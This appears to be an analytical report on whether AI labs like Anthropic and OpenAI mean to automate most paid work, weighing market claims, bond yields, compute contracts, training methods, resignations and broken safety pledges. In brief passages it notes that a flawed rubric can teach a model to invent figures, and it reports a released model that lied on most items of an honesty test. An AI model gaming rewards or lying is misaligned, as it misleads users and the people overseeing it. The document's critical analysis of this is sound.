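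The number is so large because it counts human labour. A company that sells accounting software would normally measure its market by what customers spend on such software, but Anthropic reportedly started with all the work AI models could complete. Dina (2026), in *Uber said $6tn. SpaceX said $28.5tn. Anthropic says more*, compares the result with the revenue of the 191 technology companies in a broad index of American shares, which was $2.4 trillion last year. If Mechanize's figure of $60 trillion for the world's wages is roughly right, Anthropic counts about half of all pay as within reach of its models, which is close to "most economically valuable work" measured by wages.

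The Journal's report appeared two months before the S-1 became public and described what Anthropic was expected to say. Outsiders should cite it as a reported sales pitch, not as a figure from the filing. The difference matters because investors can sue over a number in a company's S-1, but have little chance of holding the company to a number that unnamed people gave a newspaper.

Companies have a poor record of estimating the size of their markets. Uber claimed a $6 trillion market in 2019 by counting the value of every mile people travel by car or public transport. WeWork, which rented out office space, claimed $3 trillion before it abandoned its IPO. SpaceX's share price has fallen despite its estimate of $28.5 trillion, as Dina points out. Fred Hickey, who writes an investment newsletter, called Anthropic's estimate "nonsense".

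Alex Brunicki, an investor at Backed VC, told Nolan that professionals would treat it as something like a mission statement and build their own forecasts from contracts and products. He thought small investors were more likely to take it at face value. He also thought the method had some logic, since Claude arguably does a programmer's work from start to finish.

The method is more interesting than the total as evidence of the company's aim. A company that measures accountants' salaries is telling investors that it might replace accountants, at least in theory. If it only wanted to help accountants, it would measure what they spend on help. The claim would be more credible if Anthropic also made it where voters could hear it.

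Even if AI could do all $30 trillion of that work, the lab would collect only a fraction of the money. Suppose that AI automates 30% of the work, which accounts for $9 trillion in wages, and competition pushes the price of AI down to 10% of the wages it replaces. Customers across the industry then pay $900 billion. If the lab makes 20% of those sales, it collects $180 billion a year, or 2% of the wages replaced. Customers across the industry save $8.1 trillion, which they may keep as profit or pass on as lower prices.

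The result depends on the price and the lab's market share as much as on how much work AI can do.

| Invented case | Work automated | Price as a share of the wage | Lab's share of sales | Lab's yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 30% | 10% | 20% | $180 billion |
| Cheap rivals appear | 30% | 2% | 20% | $36 billion |
| Nearly everything automated, with cheap rivals | 90% | 2% | 20% | $108 billion |
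| Little automated, with weak rivals | 10% | 30% | 40% | $360 billion |

The lab earns more than three times as much in the last case as in the third, although AI does only a ninth as much work. Brunicki thinks cheap rivals are a real danger to Anthropic, because companies may turn to specialised models built on free ones.

These sums also show that investors could rationally have paid $83 a share for Anthropic while expecting AI to do only a small part of the world's work. According to Nolan, the company reportedly hopes for sales of close to $200 billion a year by the end of the decade, which is less than 1% of its supposed market. If it kept 30% of that as profit and investors valued it at 25 times its profit, it would be worth $1.5 trillion, the value at which it sold its shares. Investors would want somewhat more than that to reward them for waiting.

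### Whether bond prices reflect automation

A company's share price mostly reflects what investors expect that company to earn. Interest rates should respond to the prospects of the whole economy, so some economists have looked at those instead. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish made this argument in a January 2023 essay and later in a paper, *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*.

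Chow and his co-authors start from how people save. Someone who expects to be much richer in ten years has little reason to save now and would rather borrow. Someone who expects to be dead has no reason to save either. So if investors expected AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction, lenders would demand high real interest rates, meaning rates after subtracting inflation. In a standard formula, the real rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect times a number for how much they dislike changes in their living standards over time. With impatience of 1% and that number set at 1, growth of 2% a year implies a real rate of 3%, and growth of 30% implies 31%. Chow and his co-authors also found that, across countries, real rates tend to be higher where forecasters expect faster growth.

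Real interest rates have been far below 31%. Inflation-protected 30-year US government bonds paid roughly 2.5% for much of 2025. Chow and his co-authors concluded in 2023 that investors were not expecting transformative AI, whether safe or disastrous, within about 30 years.

Low interest rates are decent evidence that most investors don't think AI is likely to make an extra dollar worthless to its owner within 30 years, through either abundance or death, but they are almost no evidence about whether investors give this a 10% chance. If investors put the probability at p, a 30-year bond should lose a fraction p of its price today, and its annual yield should rise by −ln(1 − p)/30. That is 2.3 percentage points if p is 50%, but only about 0.35 if p is 10%. An increase of 0.35 points would be impossible to pick out among everything else that moves bond prices, such as government borrowing.

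AGI as the Charter defines it might also fail to raise interest rates, because the slow adoption Kapoor and colleagues expect would hold back growth. If the gains went to a few people, workers who feared for their jobs might save more, which would push rates down.

In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025), Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi looked at US bond yields around major AI model releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell after a release and stayed lower for weeks, for both ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds. In their simple model, this means investors had lowered their expectations of growth or had come to think extreme outcomes, good or bad, were less likely.

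It isn't obvious why a better AI model would make investors gloomier about growth. Markets react to surprises, so investors may have expected even more from these models. The study also covers only two years and a limited number of releases, and other economic news came out in the weeks after each one. The models it covers are far weaker than those of late 2026, which limits its use as evidence that automation will fail.

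In *Hedging the AI Singularity* (2025), Andrew Chen, an economist at the US Federal Reserve, models an explosion in AI that devastates most investors but benefits the owners of AI companies. People would then pay extra for AI shares as a kind of insurance, so the shares could be expensive even if investors dread automation. On this view, a high share price could partly reflect fear about who benefits, and it would be wrong to take it as a forecast of general prosperity.

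None of these tests isolates whether machines will outperform people at most paid work. Share prices also reflect competition and fear, and bond prices also reflect growth, government debt and how quickly institutions adapt.

### What an investor should ask

Investors have to care how much of the value a lab can keep, which mission statements leave out. The reported $30 trillion doesn't measure that. It would be more useful to know what customers pay for finished work relative to the wages it replaces, and whether that ratio falls when a rival releases a similar model.

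Costs matter just as much. Anthropic has promised to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on computing, and Mills notes that some of these contracts require minimum payments even if demand disappears, while customers can cut back quickly. The lab in the starting case has revenue of $180 billion. If its fixed costs are $150 billion, it makes $30 billion. If a price war then cuts its revenue by 20%, to $144 billion, it loses $6 billion, even though its software does as much work as before.

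Anthropic's directors may weigh the interests of people who lose their jobs against those of shareholders when deciding what to do with the profits, and public shareholders don't have the votes to stop them. People who lose their jobs might welcome this, but it is a risk for anyone who buys the shares as insurance against losing their own. A bookkeeper who did so could lose her job to software from one of Anthropic's cheaper rivals and lose money on the shares as well.

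## What the labs spend money and staff on

A lab that only wanted to sell office software would still need computers, engineers and training data. So only spending and staffing choices that such a lab would not make are evidence of a plan to automate most work.

### The computing bills

Anthropic had about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, according to the amended S-1 it filed on November 2, 2026. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that "substantially all" of that is for computing and infrastructure. A further amendment on November 10 raised the total to about $900.9 billion, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion in Signed AI* (AIStockWire, 2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that rate.

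OpenAI is still private and doesn't publish a comparable total, but AIStockWire used suppliers' filings and company announcements to count $730 billion in signed contracts by mid-November. In a July presentation, OpenAI expected to spend about $856 billion on computing and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to Stan (2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Its annualised revenue, a recent period's sales extended over a year, was about $50 billion at the end of November. Forlini (2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*) reports that this was roughly the same as two months earlier and 20% below the company's expectations.

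| Figure | Amount | Current yearly revenue | Years of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, all commitments and leases (November 2) | $895 billion | $68 billion | 13 |
| Anthropic, signed computing contracts only (November 14) | $672 billion | $68 billion | 10 |
| OpenAI, signed computing contracts only (November 14) | $730 billion | $50 billion | 15 |
| OpenAI, planned spending for 2026–2030 (July) | $856 billion | $50 billion | 17 |

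Rijo describes Anthropic's promised spending as spread over the next two decades, an average of about $45 billion a year, which is less than the company's current annual revenue. OpenAI's plan averages $171 billion a year, more than three times its current revenue. OpenAI is taking the bigger risk, but it could abandon its plan more easily than Anthropic could get out of its contracts.

Some of the contracts are also easier to leave than their size suggests. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, up to $45 billion in total, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the father of Claude*. Anthropic is therefore committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time. AIStockWire classes $442 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancellable, although Anthropic can end some of those if the supplier seriously breaks the terms.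 For $688 billion of OpenAI's contracts, public documents don't show whether it can cancel.

### Other reasons to buy so much computing

The simplest explanation for the labs' long computing contracts is customer demand. Anthropic spent $2.51 on computing for every dollar of revenue in early 2025, but 48 cents by the second quarter of 2026, according to Parekh. In the third quarter it spent $5 billion on short-term computing, which it said "currently costs significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. That difference gives Anthropic a good reason to sign longer contracts, whatever it thinks about AGI.

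Ordinary growth could also pay for much of what Anthropic has promised to spend. If computing takes 48 cents of each dollar of revenue, $895 billion of computing would support almost $1.9 trillion in sales, or $93 billion a year over two decades. Anthropic would reach that level if its revenue grew by less than 40% from today's level and then stayed flat. The bills will be uneven, and Anthropic will probably sign more contracts, but it doesn't need to automate most of the economy to pay them.

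OpenAI needs to grow much faster to meet the July presentation's forecast of $350 billion in revenue in 2030, seven times the current rate. That would be only 0.6% of the world's wages, if Mechanize's estimate of $60 trillion is right. But if OpenAI's software cost a fiftieth of the wages it replaced, $350 billion in sales could replace $17.5 trillion in pay. The forecast is therefore consistent with OpenAI either selling a popular tool or automating more than a quarter of all paid work.

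Fear of rivals may also explain the spending. In July OpenAI raised its planned spending on computing power from $600 billion to $750 billion to give its models an edge, according to *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026). In September an unnamed source said OpenAI still felt very short of computing power, and Jensen Huang said supply met only about 70% of demand, according to the Chinese report *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元* (鲍 and 张). When supply is short, two software companies competing for the same customers would each want to reserve capacity before the other did.

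The labs are also mostly spending other people's money, so the spending is weaker evidence of their sincerity. OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026, and Anthropic's share sale raised $81.3 billion. Tully (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic's own capital spending in the first half of the year was only $482 million, because its suppliers were paying for most of the buildings and chips. If the plan failed, the founders could lose a fortune on their shares, but investors and suppliers would lose much more.

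Some of those suppliers also invest in the labs. Nvidia put $30 billion into OpenAI's February round and Amazon put in $50 billion, while OpenAI arranged to use more of both companies' technology, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). OpenAI has promised to spend $138 billion with Amazon over eight years, so Amazon's investment could cover about 36% of that spending. Similarly, Amazon agreed to invest up to another $25 billion in Anthropic, most of it depending on milestones, and Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. Anthropic can also borrow from Amazon as Amazon delivers the computing power, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*.

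Supplier financing makes a contract cheaper for a lab whether or not the lab sincerely aims to automate most work. Anthropic would still have to find at least $75 billion from other sources to pay Amazon. Amazon's willingness to invest suggests it expects a lot of demand for AI, but it would also profit from renting computers to a lab that only made tools.

The computing commitments are therefore strong evidence that the labs expect to sell a great deal of AI, but they reveal little about whether the labs want it to replace people. How the labs train their models is better evidence on that question.

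### How an occupation becomes training data

Labs are training models to complete long tasks from start to finish. A tool that assists a bookkeeper can just answer questions and check formulas, but software that replaces the bookkeeper has to turn a pile of documents into finished accounts, which may take hours and hundreds of steps. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's software by a factor of a thousand. According to Anthropic, the engineer supervising it estimated that a person would have needed four years.

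Code is unusually easy to train on because a computer can run it to test whether it works. For most other jobs, somebody has to write the exercises and decide what counts as a good answer. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write instructions and build financial models for a project called Mercury. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals for this kind of work, said the same month that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day in total.

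A simplified version for bookkeeping, with invented details, would go like this:

1. The lab lists what bookkeepers do, such as sending invoices, running payroll and reconciling the accounts with the bank statement.
2. An experienced bookkeeper turns one of these into an exercise. She supplies a bank statement and a set of accounts containing a duplicate invoice and a suspicious payment, and asks for corrected accounts and a short summary.
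3. She writes a marking scheme, or rubric: 30 points for finding the duplicate, 30 for correcting the accounts, 30 for flagging the payment and 10 for a clear summary.
4. The model attempts the exercise four times. A program checks the totals, and another AI model uses the rubric to mark the summary. The attempts score 90, 60, 60 and 30, for an average of 60.
5. The scores serve as the reward. Training adjusts the model so that the choices it made in the 90-point attempt become more likely and those in the 30-point attempt less likely. The two average attempts change little.
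6. The lab repeats this with thousands of exercises, then tests the model on others it has never seen, to find out whether it has learned bookkeeping or only the answers.

The method works only as well as the rubric. If the bookkeeper forgets to deduct points for invented figures, the model may learn to invent them. Feedback also comes too slowly in some jobs. A lab can mark a set of accounts in seconds, but may wait years to learn whether a consultant's advice was good.

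Two Anthropic researchers have argued that the method could automate office work without further scientific advances. Sholto Douglas said in 2025 that existing algorithms were good enough if a lab had the right data, and that collecting it was "trivially worthwhile" compared with the salaries for that work. Trenton Bricken expected white-collar tasks to be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled. Pathless Path's *Why is everyone in AI talking about the end of work?* (2025) quotes both, along with several sceptics. Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, replied that getting the right data was "a HUGE if", because so much of a job depends on knowing the company and jobs keep changing. Dwarkesh Patel, who had interviewed the two researchers, thought that models that can't build up knowledge on the job could do many subtasks but couldn't serve as employees. If progress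 stopped, he expected less than 25% of white-collar employment to disappear.

Douglas's comparison with salaries also leaves out competition. Suppose an occupation has a million workers earning $60,000 each, or $60 billion a year in total. Ten thousand training exercises that each take a professional ten hours at $100 an hour would cost $10 million. Checking and computing might raise that to $100 million, about 0.2% of a year's wages. But on the assumptions used earlier for Anthropic's $30 trillion market, the lab would collect only $360 million a year from this occupation, or $72 million if cheap rivals appeared, so the training could be a poor investment for the lab even if employers benefited greatly.

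A toolmaker might buy the same exercises, since a good assistant also needs to understand bank statements. The lab's choice of what to reward matters more. In the bookkeeping example, it rewards the model for finishing the task alone. A lab that only wanted to help bookkeepers could train for that directly by scoring how well a bookkeeper performs with the software and rewarding the model for improving her performance.

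Training a model to work with people would require a person in every attempt, and a model may need millions of attempts. Labs could therefore end up training models to work alone because it is cheaper, without having decided to replace anyone. The result is still software that works alone, and outsiders trying to predict what the labs will sell should give this more weight than the labs' posts about empowering people.

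### Automating their own jobs

Labs have gone furthest in automating their own work. Claude's share of the code that Anthropic merges rose from low single digits before February 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026. The typical engineer was then merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, the median estimate among 130 members of its research teams was that they produced about four times as much with its best model as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

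Automation of research is further behind. Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by September 2026, according to *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026). Saying that Claude leads work is a stronger claim than saying it writes code to an engineer's instructions, but it is harder to check because Anthropic decides which projects count.

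Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic has each new Claude model rewrite a small training program to make it run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. One employee wrote that on good days "I can't help but think nothing I do matters", but that on other days everything breaks and they don't understand why.

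In its November 2 filing, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", Rijo reports. The definition comes from its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of safety rules for its own models, and meeting it would trigger additional rules. Investors might welcome the warning, but it also invites attention from regulators, and Anthropic is legally liable for what the filing says.

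OpenAI has published less about its own progress. Altman and Pachocki wrote in June that AI might be doing "a significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, alongside the company's researchers. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman says software engineers are becoming "higher-level managers" who supply vision, judgement and feedback instead of writing code.

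Both descriptions leave people in charge, and the labs are still hiring. When someone asked on X early in 2026 why Anthropic was advertising more than 100 developer jobs, Boris Cherny, who created its coding tool, replied that somebody has to instruct Claude, talk to customers and decide what to build next. Google, which has its own coding models, hired more than a dozen of Mechanize's engineers that September.

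Continued hiring shows that the labs haven't yet automated these jobs, but it is weak evidence about whether they want to. A lab trying to automate research as fast as possible would still hire every good researcher it could find until it no longer needed them. If a lab shipped more and better models every year with a shrinking research staff, that would be a stronger sign that AI was replacing researchers.

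An ordinary commercial motive could also explain the effort to automate research, since a toolmaker wants to build better tools faster. But a toolmaker has less reason to want a system that can design its own successor without people. Pathless Path finds it unpersuasive that so many forecasts of rapid progress begin with AI taking over the labs' own highly paid and complex jobs. Starting there is practical, because the labs understand this work best and a computer can check much of it. For the same reasons, success there wouldn't show that the method works for the jobs of social workers or sales managers.

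### What two resignations add

Companies have less control over why employees leave than over what they publish about themselves. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly (Center for AI Safety, *AISN #81*, 2026). By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit. He called the company's culture "broken", and OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary (Digital Market Reports, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, 2026).

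Coxon accused the labs of recklessness, not of exaggerating what they were trying to build. The warning makes sense only if someone might succeed in building extremely powerful AI. An employee who had seen the company privately treat AGI as a slogan would have complained about something else. The accusation is modest evidence that Anthropic's aim is real, and it counts against the claim that the lab can be trusted to make the result benefit everyone.

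Robinson's complaint is weaker evidence of the aim, because a company can have a broken safety culture whether it is building AGI or a better chatbot. It is mainly evidence about whether OpenAI will keep its safety promises. Neither resignation, as reported, was about jobs, so outsiders can learn little from them about whether the labs intend to replace office workers or share the gains with them.

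Resigning is stronger evidence of sincerity than giving an interview, since people who leave give up their salary and usually any shares they haven't yet earned. But Coxon could be sincere and still be wrong about the danger. Labs also attract people who already think AI will be extremely powerful. Someone who thought it was mostly hype might never have applied, or might have left for a better job without saying why.

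### What a toolmaker would do differently

| Conduct | Would a lab that only wanted to sell tools do it? | Weight as evidence of an aim to automate most work |
|---|---|---|
| Signing huge computing contracts | Yes, if it had enough customers and willing investors | Slight |
| Building agents that work for hours | Probably, because customers will pay to delegate | Some |
| Using AI to write its own code | Yes, to save time and test its product | Slight |
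| Training models to finish professionals' work alone, across many occupations | Less often, though working alone is also cheaper to train | Considerable |
| Trying to build AI that can develop its own successor | Possibly, to improve its tools faster | Considerable for research jobs, less for others |

The most useful thing to look for in the training data is the range of occupations it covers. A lab that meant to automate most work would pay for exercises even from occupations where it had no product and few customers, because it would eventually need them all, whereas a toolmaker would concentrate on occupations that already buy its software. OpenAI's use of bankers is a hint of the broader aim, but banks are also rich customers for an ordinary tool. Exercises from poorly paid clerical jobs would be stronger evidence, since a toolmaker would make less money from helping those workers.

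Even very broad training of this kind would be evidence of a narrower aim than the one in the Charter's definition. Files and a rubric can capture a bookkeeper's work but only part of a nurse's. The training exercises and the automated researchers are good evidence that labs want to automate much of the work people do on computers, but they don't show how seriously the labs intend to pursue automating other work.

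## How past promises and forecasts have turned out

Outsiders can judge a mission statement partly by how earlier promises and forecasts turned out. The AI labs have a short record, but other large companies have published statements of purpose for decades, and several researchers have compared those statements with what the companies did.

### Promises by companies in general

Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015), in *The value of corporate culture*, asked whether the values that companies advertise are related to their performance. They collected the values listed on the websites of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, and sorted them into nine groups. About 80% of the companies advertised innovation and 70% advertised integrity. Those that advertised integrity were no more profitable than the rest, investors did not value them more highly relative to their assets, and they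 faced class-action lawsuits about as often. The only difference was that their customers were more satisfied. Guiso and colleagues suggest that many of these values may be empty claims, since it is easy to claim integrity on a website.

Employees were a better source than companies' own statements. Guiso and colleagues also had surveys from 679 companies in which workers rated, among other things, whether "management's actions match its words". Companies that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had market valuations about 0.19 standard deviations higher. This doesn't prove that integrity raises a company's value, because being profitable can also make it easier for a company to keep its word. But it is a reason to give more weight to what a lab's staff report about its conduct than to what the lab posts about itself.

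Workers also rated integrity lower at publicly traded companies than at similar private ones. This might worry anyone relying on Anthropic's promises, since its shares now trade on the stock market. But ratings were not lower at companies that had taken venture capital, as Anthropic did.

Relatively few companies mention social issues such as the environment or diversity in their mission statements, and those that do tend to act accordingly. Mentions of employees, customers or the community are more common but have no detectable relation to how a company treats those groups, probably because companies feel obliged to include them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all promise to benefit humanity in similar words, so that promise probably doesn't show which of them is more likely to act on it.

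The closest precedent for a promise to benefit everyone is a statement by the Business Roundtable, an American business group. In August 2019, the chief executives of 181 large companies signed it, committing to deliver value to workers, customers and communities as well as shareholders. In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) followed the 128 listed US companies among the signatories for two years and read more than 600 of their documents.

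Nearly 100 of the 128 companies updated their corporate governance guidelines after signing the statement, but almost none changed how they described the company's purpose. Most of the updated guidelines restated that shareholders come first. When shareholders at 26 of the companies submitted proposals on carrying out the statement, every company opposed them, and most replied that signing had not required any change. Bebchuk and Tallarita found no company that tied its directors' pay to the interests of anyone but shareholders.

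Documents might not show changes in behaviour, so Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, compared 141 signatories' penalties for breaking federal law with those of companies of similar size and industry. The signatories broke environmental and labour laws more often before signing, and did not improve relative to the others afterwards.

Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. Companies that signed had better ratings for their treatment of employees and communities, and those ratings kept improving. Signatories were also slightly more likely to leave Russia after it invaded Ukraine. Dammann and Lawrence think signing is evidence of sincerity, because a chief executive who doesn't mean it is more likely to act inconsistently later and be publicly shamed.

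Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. Dammann and Lawrence relied mainly on commercial ratings of environmental and social performance. Raghunandan and Rajgopal found that such ratings also favoured the signatories in their sample. But they found that the ratings rise with how much a company discloses and don't correlate with its legal violations. A company has much more control over what it discloses than over what inspectors find, so the violations are better evidence. The Russian result doesn't depend on ratings, but leaving Russia was a single decision made under unusual public pressure.

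All these studies are more relevant to the labs' claims about benefit than to their technical aim. Keeping a promise to share gains with workers costs a company money, and the company can usually drop the promise without penalty. But building AGI might make a lab extremely rich, so it has a reason to try even if nobody holds it to its word. A record of broken promises to employees is therefore weak evidence about whether a company will pursue a profitable technology.

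Anthropic, unlike most Roundtable signatories, is a public benefit corporation, which would count in its favour on Bebchuk and Tallarita's test. But this status doesn't determine how much anyone receives.

### What the labs promised about safety

The labs haven't yet had to share the proceeds of AGI, so the closest evidence of whether they would is how well they have kept their safety promises. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 companies, and Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two people independently scored each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled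 the rest.

The 16 companies scored 53% on average. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), while Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model and would let a thief run it. Eleven companies scored zero on this. The paper gives the average score for protecting weights as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but the higher figure is impossible because, with 11 zeros and no score above two-thirds, the average can't exceed 21%.

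The 53% average may understate how far the companies kept their promises, because Wang and colleagues gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence. A company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft, for example. In other respects the scoring was generous. Companies that make no images or audio got full marks for labelling AI-generated ones, and all 16 got a point for reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed what any company did.

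One of the 30 items was about helping citizens understand what AI is and how it will affect them, and no company satisfied it. That is discouraging for anyone hoping that labs will prepare the public for automation, although the wording was vague enough that a more lenient scorer might have given some companies the point.

OpenAI made a more specific promise in July 2023, when it set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI smarter than people and pledged it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". For *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) spoke to about six people familiar with the team, who said it never received anything close to that. Managers repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. It disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders had resigned.

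The pledge was hard to enforce even though it specified a number. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or perhaps 1% or 2% at first with most of it in the final year. Tech Brew, citing the New Yorker, reports that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware. That is far below the first two readings but would have been on schedule under the third. OpenAI closed the team ten months into the four years, long before most of the 20% would have been due under the third reading.

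The broken pledge is fairly strong evidence against taking OpenAI's promises about safety or benefit at face value, because the company chose the figure itself and could have kept its promise. It isn't evidence against the aim of building AGI, since a company in a hurry to do that would be likely to break such a pledge if it needed the chips for products and for training better models.

Labs have since moved from individual pledges to written safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they will test for and what they will do if they find them. By December 2025, 20 companies had promised to publish one and 12 had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Publishing is the easy part. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes what happened when frameworks got in the way of a product:

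- xAI's rules barred it from releasing a model that lied more than 50% of the time on a particular honesty test. A week after adopting them, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to coding models.
- OpenAI classed GPT-5.3-Codex as highly capable at hacking, which under its framework should have triggered safeguards against a model acting on its own. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work alone for long periods. It had no reliable way to test for that.
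- Google promised fresh tests whenever an update made a model much more capable. When one of its models more than doubled its predecessor's score on a reasoning benchmark, Google pointed to tests of the older model, then said it had done additional ones.

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns for stricter rules and looks for violations, so these cases aren't a fair sample of the labs' conduct. They do show that the company that wants to release the model always decides disputed cases. The Midas Project was also one of the two groups behind "The OpenAI Files", a 2025 dossier on the company's leadership and safety culture that Fortune (2025) describes as drawing on legal documents, press coverage and insiders' accounts. The dossier and Gallagher's article are therefore not independent confirmation of each other.

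Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training if it couldn't guarantee adequate safety measures, rather than keeping the promise and interpreting it loosely. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think Anthropic gave in to that pressure. But any company that has to give something up when it crosses a threshold has a reason to find that it hasn't crossed it, including a lab that has promised to share profits once it builds AGI.

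In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 3, 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+ and xAI an F. The panel found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had replaced it.

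The grades in the Future of Life Institute's index measure how well companies meet the reviewers' standards, not how many of their own promises they keep. The institute also campaigns for caution about AI, and its index gives companies credit for endorsing a 2025 statement against building superintelligence and for answering the institute's survey. The finding about weakened pledges is more useful than the grades because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new texts.

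### Forecasts about work

A forecast about AI and jobs can fail because the technology isn't good enough or because employers don't use it. Several of the best-known forecasts don't separate these two possibilities.

| Who and when | Wording | Deadline | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | Missed in 2021; hospitals still employ radiologists |
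| Sam Altman, January 2025 | "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and "materially change the output of companies" | End of 2025 | Agents arrived; most companies reported no change in productivity |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | in "three to six months", AI is "writing 90% of the code" | September 2025 | Missed; more than 80% at Anthropic itself by May 2026 |
| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% (as Axios paraphrased him) | Between 2026 and 2030 | Not yet due |
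| Mustafa Suleyman, February 2026 | human-level performance on "most if not all professional tasks" | February to August 2027 | Not yet due |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" | September 2026 | Due, but "intern" has no agreed test |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028" | March 2028 | Not yet due; OpenAI has since softened the wording |

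In 2016 Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, though he allowed that AI might take ten years to outperform them. He later conceded that he had been thinking only of reading images and was wrong about the timing. Radiologists also talk to patients and other doctors, perform procedures and take legal responsibility. A medical student who took his advice would have given up a well-paid career in a field that is still short of staff.

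Altman's forecast was half right. AI agents started doing paid work in 2025, mostly in programming, but they don't seem to have materially changed companies' output. A survey published in February 2026 asked nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia about the previous three years. 89% said AI had not affected their company's productivity, and more than 90% said it had not affected employment. Market Monetarist's *No, AI Will Not Take Your Job Within the next Two Years*, which reports these results, adds that the average executive used AI for an hour and a half a week. Executives may not notice a small gain, but they would presumably notice a material change in output.

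Amodei didn't specify whose code he meant. Even if he meant only companies like his own, which is the most generous reading, he was at least eight months too early. He also expected AI to be writing essentially all code by March 2026. Both forecasts were wrong by months, whereas most sceptics had said the direction itself was wrong. His forecast about entry-level jobs runs until 2030, so US unemployment of about 4%, though far below 10%, can't yet refute it.

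Suleyman forecast that AI would perform and automate tasks, but Market Monetarist attacks a different claim, that AI will take all office jobs, which is much easier to refute. AI could meet Suleyman's forecast by August 2027 while most office workers still have their jobs, and both he and his critics would then claim to have been right.

OpenAI's target of an AI research intern by September 2026 is hard to judge. That month it published a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, which about 10,000 of its AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). No human intern has done anything comparable. But people chose the problem, and an intern in an AI laboratory also has to work out why an experiment failed or whether a result matters. OpenAI also wrote that month that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet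 happening, which is consistent with having an AI intern but not an AI researcher.

Altman had said of both targets that OpenAI might "totally fail". In June 2026, he and Pachocki made the second target much easier to meet, writing that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI alongside its own staff. Anthropic reported that Claude was leading 26% of its research and development in September 2026. If 26% counts as a significant fraction, OpenAI could meet the new target by matching in March 2028 what Anthropic reported 18 months earlier. Outsiders should therefore score OpenAI against the October 2025 wording and treat the June 2026 version as a revised forecast.

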